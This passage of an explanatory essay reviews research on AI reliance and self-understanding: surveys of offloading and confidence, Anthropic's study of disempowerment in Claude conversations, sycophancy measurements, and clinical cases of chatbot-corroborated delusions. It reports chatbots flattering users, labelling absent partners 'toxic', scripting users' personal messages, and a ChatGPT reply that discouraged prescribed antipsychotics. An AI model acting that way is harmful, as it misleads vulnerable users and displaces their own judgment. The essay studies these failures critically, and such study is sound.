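These relationships are modest. The largest, −0.30, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how people rated their independent judgment. But the contrast is consistent, and the two kinds of offloading were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so many people do both. For example, someone might let a chatbot write her meeting notes and then argue with it about her career.

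Both kinds of offloading also correlated equally (0.22) with feeling that AI saved time and effort, so a person can't tell which kind she is doing from how useful it feels. Checking whether she understands the output may help a little. Among people who regularly checked, dependent offloading was less strongly linked to letting AI decide what was important and what to conclude (0.21, compared with 0.48 among those who rarely checked). Its link to a loss of interest in thinking problems through was equally strong in both groups.

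The study can't show that either kind of offloading changed anyone, because the researchers did not ask people to rate their thinking at the start. The answers are also all self-reported. Someone who likes to think of herself as thoughtful will probably say that she uses AI as a starting point and, a month later, that she evaluates information carefully. The writers who pressed tab to accept biased suggestions felt in control, and many might have described themselves as autonomous offloaders.

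The trials give the distinction better support. In Bastani's experiment, full solutions did damage, while hints did none that was detectable. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. This trial is the closest to the diarist's problem, although it was about responding to other people's feelings.

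Leaving people to do more of the thinking isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues compared AI feedback that told students what to change with AI feedback that only prompted them to reflect. The odds that a student revised her work were nearly three times higher with the direct advice. Novices often didn't know what to do with a reflective question, and the same may be true of someone who has never had words for her feelings.

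### Does reliance lower confidence, or does low confidence lead to reliance?

If people who rely on AI have less faith in their own abilities, AI may have undermined their confidence, or they may have turned to it because they already lacked confidence. To distinguish these explanations, *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* (Du and Yu, 2026) surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature four times between February and November 2025. Each time, the students rated how much they relied on AI for creative writing and how confident they were that they could write a story or poem themselves.

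Du and Yu used a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether one thing tends to change before another. It checks whether a student's confidence in April predicts her reliance on AI in September, after allowing for her reliance in April, and then repeats the test with confidence and reliance swapped. The standard version is seriously flawed because it mixes up differences between students with changes in each student. If some students are always unsure of themselves and always use a lot of AI, the model can make it look as if one causes the other. Du and Yu's version avoids this by comparing each student with her own average over the year.

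Students tended to rely more on AI after their confidence fell. On five-point scales, when a student's confidence was one point below her own average, her reliance on AI in the next survey tended to be about a quarter of a point higher than usual. An extra point of reliance preceded a fall in confidence of only about a tenth of a point, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.072).

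Du and Yu call it undetermined whether reliance harms confidence, because a study of this size would detect a real effect that small only about 53% of the time. They estimate that roughly 700 students would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. The averages for the whole group barely changed during the year, so there was no general decline in confidence. But these students were already relying on AI at the time of the first survey, so any earlier loss would not show.

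Researchers also can't conclude from the model that low confidence caused the reliance. Comparing students with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as talent or upbringing, but not of things that change during the year. A demanding new course could lower a student's confidence in April and lead her to use a chatbot in September, even if her confidence had no effect on her chatbot use. The surveys were also 9 to 21 weeks apart, so they would miss a loss of confidence that lasted a weekend. To establish cause, researchers would have to change either confidence or reliance for a random half of the students, for example by giving them early practice and feedback on their own drafts, and see whether the other changed.

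Even so, the finding is a good reason to be careful with studies in which people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Some of those who asked may have been less confident from the start.

Low confidence matters especially for self-understanding because it makes the narrative deference that Byrne describes more likely. A woman whose partner has spent years telling her that she misreads everything may be the most likely to ask a chatbot what she felt, and taking the chatbot away would not restore her confidence.

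### From schoolwork to a diary

None of these researchers tested whether people became worse at interpreting their own experiences. Such a test would be hard to design, because nobody can mark a person's account of an experience the way they would mark a fraction problem. The habit of trying first seems more likely to carry over from arithmetic to personal writing, since a person can give up on a difficult sentence as easily as on a difficult sum. But the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments were paid a few dollars to solve problems they had no other reason to care about, while a diarist usually wants to understand what she is writing about and so may be less likely to give up.

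Most of the surveys rely on self-reports. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out that a survey of knowledge workers by Subramanya and colleagues linked dependence on AI to perceived rather than measured skill loss. In *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 publications and described the evidence as mostly non-causal.

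People's confidence is a poor guide to their ability. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes two sections of an economics course. Students in one section were encouraged to use AI, and they became more engaged and confident but did no better in the exams. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which frequent AI use made students more confident and more dependent.

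These beliefs still matter for self-understanding, though, even when they are wrong. If the diarist comes to think that she can't make sense of her feelings without help, she already sees herself differently, and she could ask for help more often as a result. Surveys like these can detect such a change if researchers ask about people's own feelings and motives both before and after they start using an assistant.

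Autonomous offloading in a diary might mean writing down why she thinks she left before asking the assistant to find every other evening she spent with Ruth. If she asked for the original entries instead of a summary, the assistant would search a year of writing, which software does well, and she would interpret the entries herself.

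## Evidence from real conversations and reported cases

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the topic and participants stopped using the assistant when the study ended. Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask when nobody has set them a task, such as whether to leave a partner and what to text him afterward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that the chatbot was taking over users' judgment. Two of the four researchers were working at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they did the study.

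### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the trees. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't express her view because she is short of time.

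Disempowerment in this sense is not quite the same as losing epistemic autonomy, because it depends on whether a person sees the world accurately and acts on her values, not on how she reached her views. Losing a skill counts only if she needed it for either of these, so a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered by the loss. But someone who thinks carefully for herself and reaches a false conclusion is partly disempowered.

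A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did after closing the app. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and explains her own body to her, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in her interest. Disempowerment is *actualized* when the user adopts a false belief or does something that doesn't fit her values. The researchers looked for signs of this within the conversation, such as regret.

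The analysis was automated, and no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as technical requests, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" and summarized it. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone.

The instructions for these ratings treat a remark such as "This is burnout" as a factual claim about the user, which can count as distorting reality if the chatbot is too confident. Telling the diarist "You were overwhelmed by the crowd" based on one sentence could therefore count, though offering it as one possibility probably would not.

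### Small percentages of a very large number

Anthropic published its own summary of the study, which gives the rates at each level.

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms doubtful claims or states guesses as facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgments | The user lets Claude decide what is right or who is a good person | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
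| Outsourced personal actions | Claude decides what the user should do or say | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each kind was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem. When moderate cases are included, outsourced actions were the most common, with about 13,000 conversations compared with 7,000 to 8,000 for each of the others.

One in a thousand would be 1,500 of the conversations in the study, or 100,000 a day for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues estimate 76,000 a day, using their more exact figure of 0.076% for severely distorted beliefs.

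If these conversations were spread evenly, someone who talked to Claude three times a day would have one about every 14 months. They almost certainly aren't, because some users return to the same subject repeatedly. The number of people affected could therefore be much lower than the number of conversations, and their exposure much higher than an even spread would give.

The risk also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. (The figure for relationships is about 9.5% in Anthropic's summary.) The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly talks to Claude about her marriage.

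About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations with vulnerable users had more potential for disempowerment, as did those in which users were attached to Claude, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. One user asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Like those in the surveys of students, these correlations don't show whether the reliance or the self-doubt came first.

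When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user or making overly precise claims about things nobody could know, and seldom by inventing facts. The beliefs were most often about what someone else thought or felt. In conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. Some of those partners may have been abusive, in which case the user may have needed to hear it. The model that rated the conversations had only the same one-sided accounts, so its ratings can't show which partners were abusive.

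Anthropic stresses that users generally asked for these verdicts and accepted them with little resistance. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, suggestions appeared whether or not the writer wanted them. But a person who asks for a verdict may still not examine it.

### Messages that people later disowned

The most common form of outsourced action was a complete script written by Claude. Some people asked what to say to a romantic interest and received the exact wording, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". They sent it, then came back with the reply to ask what to say next. Some of these conversations ran to more than a hundred exchanges.

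Sharma and colleagues describe one group of about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives, and then regretted it. Their comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The model that summarized the conversations was told to give illustrative quotations, not exact ones, so these may not be anyone's precise words.)

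This evidence is unusual because people rejected an AI's words about their own lives after acting on them. Unlike participants in the memory experiment, they remembered who had supplied the words. They had apparently been content to send them, and changed their minds afterward.

However, many of the messages had led to quarrels, rejection or blocking, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves that go badly. Another reported comment, "You made me do stupid things", conveniently shifts the blame to Claude. If a former partner had replied warmly, the same person might have felt that Claude had found the right words. It would be fairer to ask people whether a message expresses what they mean just after they send it, before any reply arrives.

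The same problem could hide cases in which the message succeeded. Suppose Ruth texts "Are you upset with me?" and the diarist sends Claude's answer, that she has been protecting her energy lately. The diarist may protest that those weren't her words if Ruth stops writing. But if Ruth sends back a heart, the diarist has no reason to complain, and she may come to believe that protecting her energy was why she left the dinner.

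Claude Opus found signs of actualized disempowerment through actions in about 270 conversations (0.018%), through beliefs in about 720 (0.048%), and through value judgments in none. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but they checked this part of the method on only a handful of positive examples. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. Even so, false alarms could still make up a large share of the few cases it flagged. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of the roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for outsourced action, those errors would account for about half of the 270.

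### How far to trust the ratings

To check the main ratings, the researchers compared Claude Opus's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales with one person's. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. When moderate cases are several times as common as severe ones, wrongly rating a small share of them as severe could inflate the severe total considerably. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The severe rates are therefore better read as rough magnitudes than as exact figures, and Sharma and colleagues say much the same.

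They also had no measure of anyone's authentic values. The ratings capture how much a user delegated, and people delegate for different reasons. Someone who asks "Am I wrong?" may have no view, or may already have one and want to test it against a second opinion. The ratings also rest on the idea that a good assistant offers several perspectives and leaves the judgment to the user. A friend who said "That was unkind, and you should call her" could score worse than one who asked "What matters to you here?", even if the diarist later agreed that the blunt friend had helped her more. Philosophers who think other people can strengthen a person's autonomy would want to know whether the friend was right and whether the diarist could argue back.

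Each conversation was also rated on its own. A single transcript can't show whether a user slept on Claude's advice, talked to her sister and did the opposite, or whether fifty mild conversations gradually changed how she saw herself. The gradual change is the more likely danger for someone who uses an assistant with her diary every evening.

It's fair to be wary when a company studies its own product, in this case using its own models to filter, rate and summarize the conversations. But the findings are unflattering, and the researchers released their instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. Outsiders have had little access to the conversations themselves. Anthropic (2026) has since let three outside institutions design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each, though none set out to repeat the disempowerment analysis. The institutions saw only grouped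 results, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations.

One of those teams, from Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. So people don't typically send a script word for word, though a small minority could still do it constantly.

### Why approval is a poor guide

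Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share fell below average when people appeared to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but stayed above average when they had apparently come to hold false beliefs. So disapproval seems to be a useful warning only when a person has noticed that something went wrong.

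These ratings are limited evidence because few people rate their conversations, each rating covers the whole exchange, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Users may have liked Claude's warmth and not cared that it also made the decision. But the sycophancy experiments compared different replies to similar conflicts, and people also preferred the reply that took their side.

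Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings could unintentionally make it more likely to take over people's decisions. In practice, developers often train a separate "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one the preference model scored highest.

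Having the preference model pick from more replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were. The model did little to counteract the taste for such replies that users' ratings suggest, though it had not simply absorbed that taste. The result is somewhat uncertain because the model that judged the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who used such a judge in training might get an assistant that adds the phrase but still makes the decision for the user.

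Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Asking users a week later whether they were glad they sent a message would catch some of the regret. It would catch fewer of the false beliefs, since a person who still believes her colleagues are plotting against her will probably still be grateful to the chatbot that agreed.

### Is it becoming more common?

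The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps these longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it took several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. People also talked more about personal subjects, but that can't fully explain the rise because the rate went up within those subjects too. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

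The mix of ratings may also have changed while behavior hardly did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the complaints disappear, and the worrying conversations become 50 of 600, or about 8% instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues can't say which explanation is right, and several may be right at once.

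Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) found that users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations, and that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was also 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't, and they pushed back most often about relationships.

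Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. To test them, it gave them the openings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and asked them to continue. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had also changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training.

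That is encouraging, but sycophancy and disempowerment are different measures. A chatbot that firmly tells a user she treated her brother badly isn't being sycophantic, but it could still be acting as her moral judge. Anthropic says it has begun to monitor whether Claude preserves users' autonomy, but the April study didn't report a rate for this. The transcripts also couldn't show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

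### What people say they gain

Automated ratings don't measure how these conversations seem to the people having them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 5,370 posts and their comments from 11 Reddit forums about AI companions, mental health, religion or technology. Huang and colleagues paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy.

Many people valued a listener who was always available and whom they couldn't burden. One saw a therapist only every month or two and used a chatbot to vent in between. Another, who is autistic and struggles with social relationships, found it cathartic to talk about their interests without worrying about anyone's reaction.

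Some described gains in self-understanding. One person who had felt emotionally numb began to open up to a chatbot, and became more aware of their emotions and better able to work through past problems. They also warned against letting an algorithm become a "yes man". Another said the conversations were like talking things through with a version of oneself, and had helped them develop self-empathy. A third became so absorbed in chatting that it affected their work, then told their favorite character to hold them to their goals. They thought this worked only because they had set the limits themselves.

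Others noticed a change they weren't sure they wanted. One person found comfort in chatbots when life felt overwhelming but also found it easy to rely on them instead of people, and wrote that it was "almost like they're quietly shaping how I process things". A Christian worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God, partly because the answers did help. These remarks bear on self-authorship because the writers accept that the help is real but still wonder whether they want their thinking to depend on it.

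Huang and colleagues don't say how many posts described benefits or worries, and people who post about their chatbots aren't typical users. The posts also can't show that anyone became more emotionally aware. They are better evidence that some users examine how a chatbot is affecting their thinking. The ratings of Claude's conversations could easily miss this if users do it outside those conversations.

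In an earlier study, Anthropic found that people's language typically became more positive during conversations about personal problems, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That may be true of sadness. But a user's mood would also improve if Claude wrongly told her that a quarrel was all her brother's fault, so this measure can't distinguish good support from flattery.

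### Delusions that a chatbot encouraged

Clinical reports describe the most extreme form of reframing. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a London emergency department after a week of euphoria and almost no sleep, believing that his brain had been perfected. The episode had begun after he took a large dose of psychedelic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had also been talking intensively to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o.

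He gave the doctors a transcript. ChatGPT had offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding…" It treated his question about whether he was ill as a sign that he was well, saying that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

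He recovered over the following weeks, with treatment that included a ban on using ChatGPT. He later wrote that he had come to depend on its feedback and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The case is better evidence that the chatbot's advice influenced his decision to refuse medication, since he cited that advice at the time.

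*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months by the time she reached the hospital, and doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorders, had been bullied, and probably had a virus. Nobody can say whether she would have become ill without the chatbot, either then or later.

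Cases like these show that a chatbot can support a delusion for days or months, but not how often this happens. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes the logs of 19 people who were included because they or their relatives reported psychological harm, so it can't be used to estimate a rate either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found only seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

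Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. This figure measures something different from Sharma and colleagues' 0.076%, though the two numbers are close. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, whatever the chatbot said to them, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot could have distorted someone's beliefs. The chatbot may have urged some of the people OpenAI counted to see a doctor. A second model gave the man in London that advice when he later tried the same prompt on it.
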